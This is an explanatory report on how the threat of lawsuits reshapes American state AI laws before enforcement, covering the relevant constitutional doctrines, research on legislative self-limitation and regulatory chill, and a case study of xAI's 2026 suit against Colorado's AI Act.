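# How the threat of lawsuits changes state AI laws before they are enforced

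## What can happen to a state AI law between its signing and its first enforcement?

State AI laws are American state statutes that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, counts more than 149 significant ones in at least 40 states since 2019, on subjects such as hiring and health care. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, so these state laws are often the only rules written specifically for AI.

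A state law rarely binds anyone on the day the governor signs it, and months or years can pass before an official first enforces it against a company. Before then, a company, a trade association or the federal government can ask a court to block the law, which is called a pre-enforcement suit. Some of these suits end in a ruling, while others end sooner because the state delays, rewrites or repeals the law. A legislature may also drop a provision because it expects a suit. Colorado repealed its AI Act in May 2026, five weeks after the AI company xAI sued over it. Illinois passed a stricter safety law despite federal threats against state AI laws. Judging how much the threat of litigation explains in cases like these requires knowing what a court could have done to the law, and when.

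### The stages of a law's life

Colorado's act, Senate Bill 24-205, went through most of the usual steps. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, to take effect on February 1, 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators moved that date to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts' note on the case, *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. The act left important details to rules that the state attorney general would write, and made the attorney general its only enforcer, with civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

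Federal courts will not hear a challenge to a bill that is still before the legislature, because it is not yet law. Opponents can only warn legislators, in letters and testimony, that a provision is unconstitutional. Legislators who believe them, or who do not want to pay for the litigation, may take the provision out. Anticipation here means drafting, cutting or dropping a provision because a court challenge seems likely. It is hard to trace because it leaves no court record. Once the bill passes, the governor can veto it, or sign it and ask the legislature to fix it later.

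Once a state AI law is signed, opponents can challenge it in court. The months before it takes effect are a natural time to sue, because the text is settled and companies have to start spending money on compliance. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, challenged Florida's and Texas's social media laws during this period. The legislature can also postpone a signed law, repeal it, or pass a narrowing amendment, which reduces whom the law covers or what it requires.

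Rulemaking often overlaps with this period. The attorney general proposes rules, takes comments and adopts a final text that defines the statute's broad terms. Companies can use the comments to press for a narrowing interpretation, an official reading under which the law covers less than its words allow. If a suit is already pending, both sides may prefer to wait for the rules before arguing about what the law means.

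First enforcement usually begins quietly, with an investigation or a demand for documents. A company can still defend itself by arguing that the law is unconstitutional. But by then it has either paid to comply or risked penalties, which is why companies prefer to sue first.

### How a company can sue before enforcement

States are generally immune from private lawsuits in federal court, but plaintiffs can sue the official who would enforce a law. This way around the immunity comes from a dispute over railroad fares. In 1906 and 1907, Minnesota capped what railroads could charge, with fines of up to $10,000 and prison terms of up to five years for violations. Railroad shareholders sued the state's attorney general, Edward Young. A federal court ordered him not to enforce the newest statute, which had not yet taken effect, and held him in contempt when he tried to enforce it in state court.

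The Supreme Court ruled against Young by 8 to 1, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Ex parte Young (1908)*. Justice Rufus Peckham reasoned that an official who enforces an unconstitutional law acts without the state's authority and so is not protected by the state's immunity. The Court also held the statutes unconstitutional because their penalties were so heavy that no railroad could risk breaking the law to test it. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, thought the real aim of the suit was "to tie the hands of the State."

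This is why xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, rather than the state. The official being sued must have some connection to enforcing the law. In an earlier case over Alabama bridge tolls, the Court dissolved an injunction because no official had the job of enforcing the law. A statute that only private plaintiffs can enforce is therefore harder to block in advance.

The company must also have standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant causes and the court can remedy. Before the law is enforced, this depends on whether the company faces a credible threat of enforcement. The leading case is Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus (2014), in which an anti-abortion group challenged an Ohio ban on false statements in election campaigns. The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit go ahead. According to SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, it did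 so because the group had described specific statements that it meant to make and that the law arguably prohibited, and had been the target of a complaint in a recent election.

A new AI law has no record of past enforcement, but this has not been a great obstacle to companies that sue before the state enforces it. In Virginia v. American Booksellers Association (1988), the state had not said it would leave its new law unenforced, and the Supreme Court saw no reason to assume that it would. An attorney general can weaken a company's claim to standing by promising not to enforce the law, but the law then goes unused.

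A full lawsuit can take years, so much depends on the preliminary injunction, a court order that stops enforcement while the case continues. Under Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), a plaintiff has to show four things:

- it is likely to win the case in the end;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships tips in its favor;
- the order is in the public interest.

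In constitutional cases, a company that shows it is likely to win tends to meet the other requirements for a preliminary injunction too. The Supreme Court has treated even a short loss of free speech as irreparable harm, and a company can rarely recover the cost of complying with an invalid state law because the state's immunity blocks damages. A judge's early prediction about who will win can therefore keep a state from enforcing its law for a long time.

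### How much of the law, and for whom

A company can argue that a law is unconstitutional as applied to its own conduct or on its face, meaning as a whole. Facial challenges are harder to win. The challenger normally has to show that the law has no valid applications. In free speech cases, it only has to show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones.

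In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court set aside two appeals court rulings on state laws restricting how platforms remove or demote users' posts. One ruling had blocked Florida's restrictions, and the other had upheld Texas's. The parties had argued almost entirely about feeds like Facebook's, but the laws might also cover direct messages, online marketplaces and payment services, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's briefing *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). A court now has to work out everything a law covers before it can strike down the whole law.

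Doing that for a broad AI law takes a lot of work. Colorado's act covered lending, hiring, housing, insurance and more, and much of the software involved may not be expressive. But Moody also helped technology companies. The majority said platforms make protected expressive choices when they select and order posts, and xAI has cited the case to argue that the way it trains and tunes its chatbot, Grok, is protected too.

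Trump v. CASA (2025) limited who is protected when a plaintiff wins an injunction. Several federal courts had barred the government from enforcing a presidential order on birthright citizenship against anyone in the country. The Supreme Court held that such universal injunctions probably exceed the courts' powers, and narrowed them to what would give "complete relief to each plaintiff with standing to sue," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court limits nationwide injunctions in Trump birthright citizenship case*. The Yale Journal on Regulation noted that courts can still issue a wider order when a plaintiff cannot get full relief without one.

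CASA concerned a federal policy, but its reasoning is about the power of federal courts, so it should apply to state laws too. If one AI developer wins an injunction, its competitors may still have to comply with the law unless they sue too or belong to an association that has sued for its members. Repeal frees every company at once, so an industry can now gain more from pushing a state to repeal a law than from beating the state in court.

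### The grounds for a challenge

Technology companies have often relied on the First Amendment to challenge state laws. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, and the state must prove the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law that burdens speech without regard to content usually gets intermediate scrutiny, which laws survive more often.

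Requiring a company to publish something also restricts speech and can trigger strict scrutiny. Some commercial disclosures face an easier test, from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a company's own goods or services if the requirement is reasonably related to a sufficient state interest and not unduly burdensome. According to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026), courts have accepted requirements to publish existing terms of service, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny when that state demanded reports on how platforms treat categories such as hate speech. A requirement that an AI developer publish its existing safety protocol looks like the terms-of-service cases, while a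 requirement to publish an opinion on how dangerous its model is would be easier to challenge.

The dormant Commerce Clause is a limit on state laws that courts infer from Congress's power over commerce among the states. It mostly stops a state from favoring its own businesses over outsiders. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though most of the pork came from outside the state. All nine justices rejected a near-automatic rule against state laws that control conduct in other states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023). Courts can still use an older balancing test to strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local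 benefits, but the justices did not agree on when to apply that test.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that laws such as New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most capable models, fail this balancing test because they would do little for safety. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, written for the research group LawAI, Bullock (2025) replies that this is a policy judgment, and that New York's legislature made the opposite one. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that online companies can now adjust their products state by state, which makes different state rules less of a burden. That seems right for a chatbot's features, but it is less convincing for duties that apply while a company trains a model, since the same model normally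 serves every state.

A law violates due process if it is too vague for people to know what it forbids, or if it leaves officials to decide that as they enforce it. xAI argued that terms in Colorado's act, such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system," were too vague. Clear rules from the attorney general can resolve some of these complaints, which is one reason the timing of rulemaking matters.

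Equal protection restricts laws that treat people differently by race or sex. In Colorado, xAI challenged an exemption for efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination," saying it wrote discrimination into the law. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the United States may join a private equal protection suit against a state as a party, a step called federal intervention, if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that it did so in Colorado.

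The last ground is preemption, in which valid federal law displaces state law. Congress can expressly preempt state law in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption, for example where a company cannot obey both laws or where the state law interferes with what Congress was trying to do. Federal regulations can also preempt state law if Congress has given the agency the authority.

An executive order cannot cancel a state AI law, because the president has no general power to cancel state laws. The order that President Trump signed in December 2025 against state AI laws is a set of instructions to federal officials. It gave the Justice Department no new legal powers, as the Brennan Center points out, so any federal suit has to rest on the Constitution or an existing federal law. The order can still make a suit more likely, and state legislators may react to that. Congress could go much further.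 In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

### Two kinds of AI law

Frontier AI safety laws aim to prevent catastrophic harm by placing duties on the developers of the most capable models. California, New York and Illinois have such laws, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois also requires outside safety audits. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed, according to Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026).

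Automated-decision laws cover the use of AI in decisions about people, such as hiring, lending or housing. Colorado's act, one of these laws, required the developers of high-risk systems and the businesses using them to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and to document and disclose how they did so.

Automated-decision laws and frontier laws are open to different legal challenges. An automated-decision law defines discrimination and requires companies to prevent it, which invites equal protection and vagueness claims. Frontier laws have few rules about how to treat individuals, but they require companies to publish information and they apply to developers wherever they are, so challenges are more likely to rest on compelled speech and the dormant Commerce Clause. Much of the direct evidence from litigation concerns automated-decision laws and other AI rules, such as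 California's on election deepfakes. For frontier laws, more of the evidence has to come from the bills themselves and from what legislators and governors removed before signing.

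## How can a lawsuit that no judge decides change a law?

A company that challenges a state law wants to stop having to obey it. A court can grant that relief, but so can state officials, who often have reasons to act before a judge rules. Sometimes a credible threat to sue is enough to make them act.

### Who gives way, and why

The threat of a lawsuit can first change a law while legislators are still writing the bill. The sponsor, the legislature's lawyers or the governor's staff may seek changes because they expect a suit, for instance if they worry that one doubtful clause puts the rest of the bill at risk. A company may not have to threaten to sue if legislators have seen courts block similar laws elsewhere.

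After the governor signs a bill, the legislature can still postpone its effective date. Supporters often find this easier to accept than repeal because the law survives. Postponement also makes a lawsuit less urgent, since a company has trouble showing imminent injury from a law that won't apply for another year. But legislators postpone laws for other reasons too, such as unfinished rules, and Colorado's legislators postponed the state's AI Act months before xAI sued.

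An attorney general can act faster than a legislature through a non-enforcement agreement, in which the state promises the plaintiff not to enforce the law for a time. The two sides often ask the judge to enter the promise as an order. The plaintiff gets roughly what a preliminary injunction would have given it, and the attorney general avoids an early hearing and the risk of an unfavorable opinion that other companies could cite. The companies that the agreement covers can ignore the law for now, though it has not been repealed.

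An attorney general who wants to keep enforcing most of the law may prefer to interpret it narrowly. The attorney general can use a rule, a guidance document or a court filing to interpret a broad term as excluding the plaintiff or the most doubtful applications. This can defeat the plaintiff's standing to sue, because a company that the law does not cover has little reason to fear enforcement. Federal judges are wary of interpretations that a later attorney general could abandon, so a binding rule helps the state more than an informal assurance.

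The legislature can also amend the law to narrow it, or repeal it. Repeal normally ends the case because there is nothing left to block. A state that loses a civil rights suit usually has to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees, but in Lackey v. Stinnie (2025), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who had won only a preliminary injunction could not collect those fees after the state repealed the law. A state facing a preliminary injunction therefore has a financial reason to repeal the law before the final judgment.

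A consent judgment ends the case with a court order whose terms the attorney general and the plaintiff have agreed on. The order may permanently bar enforcement of the law, and a judge signs it without ruling on any disputed argument. An attorney general may agree because the law looks indefensible, or because he or she opposed it from the start. Legislators who voted for the law may have no say. A consent judgment is harder to undo than a non-enforcement agreement, which lapses at the end of its term.

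Finally, a suit against one state can change laws in others. Legislators often borrow bills from each other, and those considering a similar bill may wait for the outcome, copy the narrowed version or drop their own. A company that sells the same product everywhere may care more about those other states than about the one it sued.

### A rule for deciding whether to fight

A state may give way even when it would probably win. To see why, suppose that it can either defend a strong law or switch to a narrow law that nobody would challenge. The choice depends on five quantities:

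- S, the value of the strong law to the state;
- N, the value of the narrow law;
- p, the chance that the strong law survives in court;
- d, the share of a law's value that is left after the delay that litigation causes;
- C, the cost of the defense.

If the state ends up with nothing when it loses, it should defend the strong law only if p·d·S − C is greater than N.

For illustration, suppose S = 100, N = 60, p = 0.7, d = 0.8 and C = 5. Defending the strong law is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 51. The narrow law is worth 60, so the state narrows the law even though the strong version had a 70% chance of surviving.

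If the state can still enact the narrow law after losing, it fights instead. That option adds (1 − p)·d·N = 0.3 × 0.8 × 60 = 14.4 to the value of defending, raising it to 65.4.

| Change to the example | Value of defending | Value of narrowing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 60 | Narrow |
| The defense is free (C = 0) | 56 | 60 | Narrow |
| There is no delay (d = 1) | 65 | 60 | Defend |
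| The state can enact the narrow law after losing | 65.4 | 60 | Defend |

With these numbers, removing the delay would change the state's choice, but removing the legal bill would not. This is partly why the preliminary injunction matters so much. If the judge denies it, the law takes effect while the case continues, and the state loses much less by fighting. The fallback matters about as much, because it lowers the chance of winning the state needs before it should fight from over 81% to 53%.

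Whether a state has a fallback depends on politics and on when its legislature meets. Texas's legislature, for example, holds a regular session only every other year. The majority that passed the strong law may also lose an election before the case ends, or nobody may want to reopen the subject after a defeat in court.

Whether the state should fight also depends on the stakes. With the other numbers unchanged and no fallback, it should fight once the strong law is worth more than about 116, or almost twice as much as the narrow one. *Regulatory Chill and the Effect of Investor State Dispute Settlements* presents an economic model of arbitration between companies and governments that has a similar implication. In that model, governments hold back when the losses from a badly matched regulation are intermediate, rather than when they are very high.

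The rule leaves out several things that affect the state's choice. A court may strike down one section and leave the rest, so losing can do less damage than the rule assumes. The narrow law might also be challenged in court, which would reduce the benefit of giving way. A governor may win votes by fighting an unpopular company, and a state with a reputation for giving in quickly may attract more threats. The rule also treats the state as a single decision-maker, but the attorney general, who runs the law's defense, may not value the law as its supporters in the legislature do.

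### Legislatures that limit themselves

Political scientists call it autolimitation when a legislature "censors its own behavior preemptively in anticipation of judicial review," a definition by Georg Vanberg that Engst quotes in *From Guardian to Policy Maker*. Much of the research is about Europe, where some constitutions let politicians take a law to a constitutional court before anyone has enforced it.

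France is the classic case. Since 1974, any 60 members of either house of parliament have been able to refer a newly adopted law to the Constitutional Council, which has up to 30 days to rule. Referring a law had almost no downside for the opposition. According to Stone Sweet's *Judicialization and the Construction of Governance*, opposition parties referred about 30% of the legislation adopted after 1981, excluding ratifications of international agreements, and the Council annulled at least part of the law in 57% of referrals.

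Opposition parties soon learned to use the threat by itself, offering not to refer a bill if the government changed it. Stone Sweet describes this as a kind of "constitutional blackmail." In the 1980s, such threats set off debates after which parliament adopted hundreds of amendments, rewriting dozens of important bills. The government also began to have its legal adviser, the Council of State, check whether each draft bill was constitutional before it reached parliament.

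The decision rule above does not explain this behavior well. French governments faced little delay and no legal fees, and they could often pass a corrected law after losing. When the Council rejected a nationalization bill in 1982 because it paid shareholders too little, the government put the Council's compensation formula into a new bill, which raised the cost by 25%. Under the rule, a government in that position should try the strong version of a law every time. French governments weakened their bills anyway, so losing probably hurt them in some other way.

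Schroeder (2022) writes in *Pushing Boundaries* that a defeat in court can humiliate lawmakers publicly and take up scarce legislative time to repair the law. In Schroeder's model, b is the value of a policy to a lawmaker who would obey the court, and c is the harm to that lawmaker if the court strikes it down. The lawmaker goes ahead freely as long as the chance that the policy is unconstitutional is below b/(b + c). The model assumes that c is greater than b, so this limit is always below 50%. If b is 100 and c is 150, the lawmaker accepts a risk of up to 40%. If c rises to 300, the limit falls to 25%. Above the limit, the lawmaker sometimes holds back.

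In *Abstract judicial review, legislative bargaining, and policy compromise*, Vanberg models bargaining in parliament and finds that the majority proposes more moderate bills when a minority can send a law to court. Vanberg concludes that this anticipatory effect is the most important effect of judicial review. If that is right, counting the laws that courts strike down misses most of the courts' influence.

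But legislators do not always back down. Schroeder interviewed former German lawmakers and ministers, who said they used past rulings and expert testimony to judge the risk of a defeat in court, and some were willing to take that risk. In December 2008 the German parliament let police covertly monitor suspects' online activities, even though the Constitutional Court had struck down nearly the same provisions in a state law months earlier. Schroeder then studied the federal laws from 1977 to 2015 that the court reviewed, and found that it was less inclined to strike down a law when lawmakers had dismissed credible advice that it was unconstitutional. He argues that such defiance makes judges expect the government to ignore an unfavorable ruling.

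An American state should not count on similar deference. A federal judge can hold an attorney general in contempt for enforcing a blocked law, as happened to Edward Young in Minnesota. American lawmakers also face a slower and more expensive process than the French did, which gives them more reason to limit themselves. Researchers have studied state abortion laws to test whether lawmakers do so.

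### Chilling in investment arbitration

Researchers have also studied how governments respond when companies threaten to bring claims under investment treaties. More than 3,000 of these treaties let foreign investors seek compensation from a government before a panel of private arbitrators, a process called investor-state dispute settlement. The arbitrators can order the government to pay, sometimes hundreds of millions of dollars, but they cannot make it repeal a law. Critics say this risk causes chilling, where governments fail to adopt or enforce rules they wanted because they fear litigation.

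*Regulatory Chill in a Warming World* (Tienhaara, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of regulatory chill. In internalization chill, officials consider the risk of a dispute before they start drafting any policy that affects foreign investors. In threat chill, a government drops or weakens a particular measure after an investor threatens to bring a claim. In cross-border chill, a claim against one government makes others delay similar rules.

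The evidence for internalization chill is mixed. Tienhaara describes one set of interviews in which most Canadian federal regulators knew little about investment claims, although senior officials and agencies that had been through a dispute knew more. Another set, with provincial regulators, found that ministries had changed how they made decisions to account for the risk, and that government lawyers played a key role. Both findings can be true, because regulators who don't know about a treaty may still have to send their drafts to lawyers who do. *Stakeholder perceptions on the impact of trade and investment agreements on nutrition* reports that, in small island states, some interviewees said legal threats had reduced the political will to regulate food before anyone had developed a policy.

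Canada's experience with tobacco is an example of threat chill. In the 1990s the government proposed plain packaging, which removes logos and brand colors from cigarette packs. Tobacco companies argued that this would take their trademarks and entitle them to hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation under the North American Free Trade Agreement. These threats were a major factor in parliament's decision to abandon the proposal, according to research reviewed in *International investment liberalization, transnational corporations and NCD prevention policy non-decisions*.

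A threat can work without a strong legal argument. *The Policy Dystopia Model*, a study of the tobacco industry's political tactics, quotes a British American Tobacco document about trade-law arguments. The company thought that even when these were inconclusive, "they should be used uniquely to lobby local governments in our favour." Tienhaara adds that officials who know little about investment law are less likely to notice that an investor is bluffing.

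Cross-border chill is the kind of regulatory chill most like the effect of a suit against the first state to pass a new type of AI law. Philip Morris brought a claim against Uruguay in 2010 over large health warnings and a limit of one variant per cigarette brand, and another against Australia in 2011 over plain packaging. The company lost both cases (Voon and Mitchell, 2016, *Philip Morris vs. tobacco control*). New Zealand delayed its plain packaging law while the Australian case was running and passed it in September 2016, after both rulings.

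People draw opposite conclusions from these cases. *After Philip Morris II*, a commentary on a Wolters Kluwer legal blog, took the companies' defeats as evidence against chilling, since Uruguay's and Australia's rules stayed in place. Tienhaara replies that Uruguay's government admitted it could not have defended itself without money from a foundation set up by Michael Bloomberg, and that the important effect was the delay in other countries. The New Zealand case supports this reply. The final outcome in Australia is little evidence of what other governments did while the case was still undecided.

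But these cases may be unusual. Berge and Berger (2019), in *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill*, noted that the evidence for chilling consisted mostly of anecdotes and case studies. Carolina Moehlecke's dissertation on tobacco rules, *Information and risk*, tests for chilling more systematically. Moehlecke tracked the adoption of anti-smoking policies in 95 countries, month by month, from 1973 to 2016, and compared policies that companies had challenged in international lawsuits with similar policies they had not challenged. The challenged policies spread more slowly while the lawsuits were running.

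Moehlecke's interviews and documents suggest that governments with little experience of arbitration did not know how large the risk was, so they waited to learn more from the cases. After that, developed countries promptly adopted the challenged policies and developing countries did not. The same suit therefore delayed a law in some countries and may have prevented it in others, depending on whether the government could afford to lose.

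The study covers only a few policies and a single, unusually litigious industry. Companies also choose which rules to challenge, and they may pick ones that governments would have adopted more slowly anyway. The timing of the slowdown makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but does not rule it out. A later paper, *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty* (Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen, 2021), cites a 2020 article by Moehlecke as evidence that chilling has limits even where it is most likely.

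In that paper, Moehlecke and her coauthors also studied what happens to a rule after a company brings a claim. They found 370 arbitrations, filed between 1987 and 2017, in which they could identify the disputed regulation. In 87 of them, or 24%, the government had moved the regulation toward the company's wishes by 2018. In 20 of those cases, it did so despite winning the arbitration. They confirmed that the regulation had not changed in 180 cases and could not tell in 134. These counts add up to more than 370, so the 24% is approximate. It also includes rules that expired or that domestic courts struck down, which may have been unrelated to the claim, and it leaves out rules that governments dropped before a company filed.

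These figures do not carry over directly to American states. Arbitration threatens a government's budget but leaves the law in force, so C in the decision rule is high. A pre-enforcement suit in federal court threatens the law itself, mostly through p and d. The state's immunity protects it from damages, so it risks less money than a small country facing Philip Morris. But Moehlecke found that governments wait because they lack information about an untested legal claim, and that reason applies equally to a legislature considering an AI bill while another state's law is in court.

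### How to tell whether a threat caused a change

Legislators may narrow a law after a lawsuit for reasons other than the lawsuit. Companies that sue also lobby, run advertising campaigns and threaten to move jobs elsewhere, and these tactics reinforce each other. In Australia, the tobacco industry's advertisements warned that plain packaging would waste taxpayers' money on litigation, making the legal threat part of the lobbying. Tienhaara (2010), in *Regulatory Chill and the Threat of Arbitration*, argued that studying regulatory chill calls for the methods of political scientists more than those of lawyers, because the question is why officials acted as they did. Five kinds of evidence can help answer that question.

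Timing is the easiest evidence to check. A threat cannot explain a change that legislators had already agreed on, while a change within days of a complaint suggests that the complaint may have prompted it. But timing can mislead when a law is about to take effect, because the approaching date gives companies a reason to sue and legislators a last chance to amend. The lawsuit and the amendment will often come within the same few weeks even if neither causes the other. Colorado repealed its AI Act five weeks after xAI sued, but the law was also due to take effect the following month.

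Successive drafts of a bill show what legislators removed and when. The most useful comparison is between the last draft before a lawsuit threat and the first one after it. Bills usually get narrower as they move through a legislature, so a cut is stronger evidence of the threat's effect if the provision had already survived ordinary lobbying.

The reasons officials give are harder to use as evidence. Tienhaara points out that few want to admit they dropped a good policy out of fear, so some chilling goes unnoticed. Officials can also exaggerate a legal threat to justify something they already wanted to do. Stone Sweet describes how the European Community lost a trade case that the United States brought in 1988 over payments to oilseed processors, then used the ruling to replace a costly program that France had kept it from reforming. An American governor who dislikes a bill can similarly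 blame the courts. Private legal memos and emails are therefore better evidence than press releases, especially if the writers did not expect them to be published.

Comparing the cuts with the legal claims can also help show whether the suit caused them. Suppose a complaint challenges a duty to publish risk assessments as compelled speech. If the legislature removes that duty but keeps expensive requirements that the complaint does not mention, the suit is a likely cause. Ordinary lobbying over costs is a better explanation if the legislature removes the expensive requirements instead. Full repeal is harder to interpret because it also removes provisions that no one had challenged.

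The strongest evidence comes from comparing threatened states with similar states that nobody threatened. If both groups narrow their bills equally, the threat probably explains little. The comparison also has to include threats that failed. Tienhaara describes a claim that Dow AgroSciences brought against Canada over Quebec's ban on a lawn pesticide. Other provinces and cities were considering similar bans at the time. Dow asked for only two million Canadian dollars, less than such a case usually costs to fight, so several observers suspected it wanted to scare those other governments. The parties settled, and the case does not seem to have held back pesticide regulation in Canada.

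Even a careful comparison of threatened and unthreatened states can understate the effect of litigation on AI laws. Legislators everywhere read about a suit against Colorado or a federal threat against state AI laws, and may cut their own bills in response. If they do, litigation has affected the unthreatened states too, and the comparison misses that part of the effect.

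## What did the xAI lawsuit do to Colorado's AI Act?

Colorado's governor and attorney general had been trying to change the state's AI Act for almost two years when xAI sued the state on April 9, 2026. Three weeks before the suit, a working group set up by the governor had agreed on a draft replacement. Any estimate of what the suit changed has to start from that draft.

### Two years of failed repairs

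Legislators introduced Senate Bill 24-205 on April 10, 2024, less than a month before their session ended. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in May "with reservations." He noted that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, while this act regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. He asked legislators to reconsider that approach before the act took effect. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) recounts much of this history because the doubts of Colorado's own leaders helped the company's case.

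In June 2024, Polis, Attorney General Philip Weiser and the bill's Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise the act. A replacement bill, SB 25-318, failed, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Colorado AI Act Working Group Revision 2026*. In May 2025, Polis, Weiser and four other prominent Democrats asked the legislature to postpone the act until January 2027. That August, Weiser said publicly that the act was "really problematic" and needed fixing.

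Polis called a special session the same month. As introduced, SB 25B-004 would have repealed most of the act and replaced it with a light transparency law. Disputes about liability stalled both that rewrite and a competing one, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). Legislators settled for moving the effective date to June 30, 2026.

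In October, Polis brought together a working group that met in private. Business and technology groups often disagreed with civil rights and labor groups. Employers were also pressing for change outside the meetings. The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026) reports that a multibillion-dollar technology company that had decided to leave Colorado cited the AI rules.

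On March 17, 2026, Polis announced that the group had unanimously agreed on a draft that would repeal the 2024 act before it took effect and replace it with a narrower law starting January 1, 2027. Rodriguez told Axios Denver that the group had "kept the framework" and was trying to keep the important parts (Cole, *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*). But no legislator had introduced the draft as a bill when xAI sued on April 9.

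### xAI's six claims

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked the court to declare the act unconstitutional and to stop Weiser from enforcing it against xAI. To have standing, it needed to show that the act covered its chatbot, Grok. Its consumer terms forbid customers to use Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about people. It therefore relied mostly on its business products, whose terms contain no such ban and which customers use in fields such as health care and finance.

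Two of the six claims concerned free speech. xAI argued that choosing training data, tuning a model and writing its standing instructions are all expressive choices. It said it would have to change Grok to avoid discriminatory results, for example by re-weighting its training data or adding filters, and that this would deprive users of information they had a right to receive. xAI also argued that the act discriminated by viewpoint because it exempted efforts to increase diversity.

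xAI's other free speech claim challenged the act's disclosure rules. The act required developers to give their business customers documents on how they tested for and reduced bias, publish a summary, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had discriminated. xAI argued that the more lenient Zauderer test for factual disclosures did not apply, because the disclosures advertised nothing and writing them would force the company to take a side on what counts as discrimination. It cited the same federal court's 2025 decision in NetChoice v. Weiser to support strict scrutiny of required statements about a product's risks.

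Two more claims concerned interstate commerce. The act protected Colorado residents wherever they were, and xAI gave the example of a resident who visits an out-of-state clinic that uses Grok for a medical decision. xAI argued that a state cannot directly regulate such a transaction. It also argued that the act's burden on national commerce clearly exceeded its local benefits, and as evidence of the burden it quoted Weiser's remark that the law was "really problematic."

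xAI argued that terms such as "historical discrimination" and "reasonable care" were too vague. Finally, it argued that the act violated equal protection because a developer that altered its model to increase diversity would get a safe harbor, while one that did not would face the full risk of enforcement.

The court suspended Weiser's June 12 deadline to answer, so Colorado never had to respond to these arguments. Some of them look weak. Judges routinely apply "reasonable care" in negligence cases. The exemption covered only expanding "an applicant, customer, or participant pool," which sounds more like recruiting widely than preferring some applicants over others. The act also may not have affected a chatbot developer much. The National Association of Attorneys General has described it as covering predictive systems that make decisions, not generative ones like ChatGPT, according to Mealey's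 *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026). The disclosure claim was probably more dangerous for the state, given the 2025 decision.

### The federal intervention

On April 24, the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. It relied on the intervention provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, 42 U.S.C. § 2000h-2, which covers suits over discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche signed the one-page certificate of public importance that the provision requires.

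Weiser did not oppose the request, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day. In his order, reproduced in the docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Domenico explained that the statute gives the United States an unconditional right to intervene. He confirmed that xAI had brought an equal protection claim, that Blanche had certified the case and that the request was timely. He did not have to consider whether the claim was likely to succeed.

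The department's complaint was limited to equal protection. It argued that the act's duty to prevent discrimination held companies responsible for unequal outcomes, so they would adjust their systems by race and sex to avoid liability. It also argued that under the act's diversity exemption, the same conduct could be legal or illegal depending on the group it favored. Announcing the intervention, Justice Department official Harmeet Dhillon said such laws made companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (Justice Department, 2026).

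The argument about unequal outcomes applies well beyond Colorado. Federal employment law has long allowed claims over practices that disadvantage a protected group, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. If requiring companies to watch for such effects is itself discrimination, that law is in doubt too. A state could avoid the exemption argument by deleting one clause, but the argument about outcomes would threaten almost any law against algorithmic discrimination.

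Weiser did not oppose the department's joining the lawsuit. But after President Trump's December 2025 executive order singled out Colorado's act, he had said he would go to court if the federal government withheld money over it. He seems to have been more willing to defend the state's right to pass AI laws than to defend this particular law.

### An agreement that a judge approved

xAI and Weiser filed a joint motion on April 24 to suspend the case and pause enforcement. Later that day the Justice Department filed a revised version for all three parties. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the revised motion on April 27.

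The court entered a non-enforcement agreement as an order; it did not block the law. The headline of MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law* (2026) describes this accurately. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), Chung applied the court's usual factors for pausing a case and found that a pause would save the parties money, would not hurt xAI or people outside the case, and was in the public interest. He did not assess whether xAI was likely to win, which he would have had to do before granting a contested preliminary injunction.

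The sequence of filings also suggests that federal intervention did not produce the agreement. On the day the department joined the case, xAI and Weiser already had a version of the agreement that did not include it, so they had probably been negotiating before then. Weiser may still have known that the department would join.

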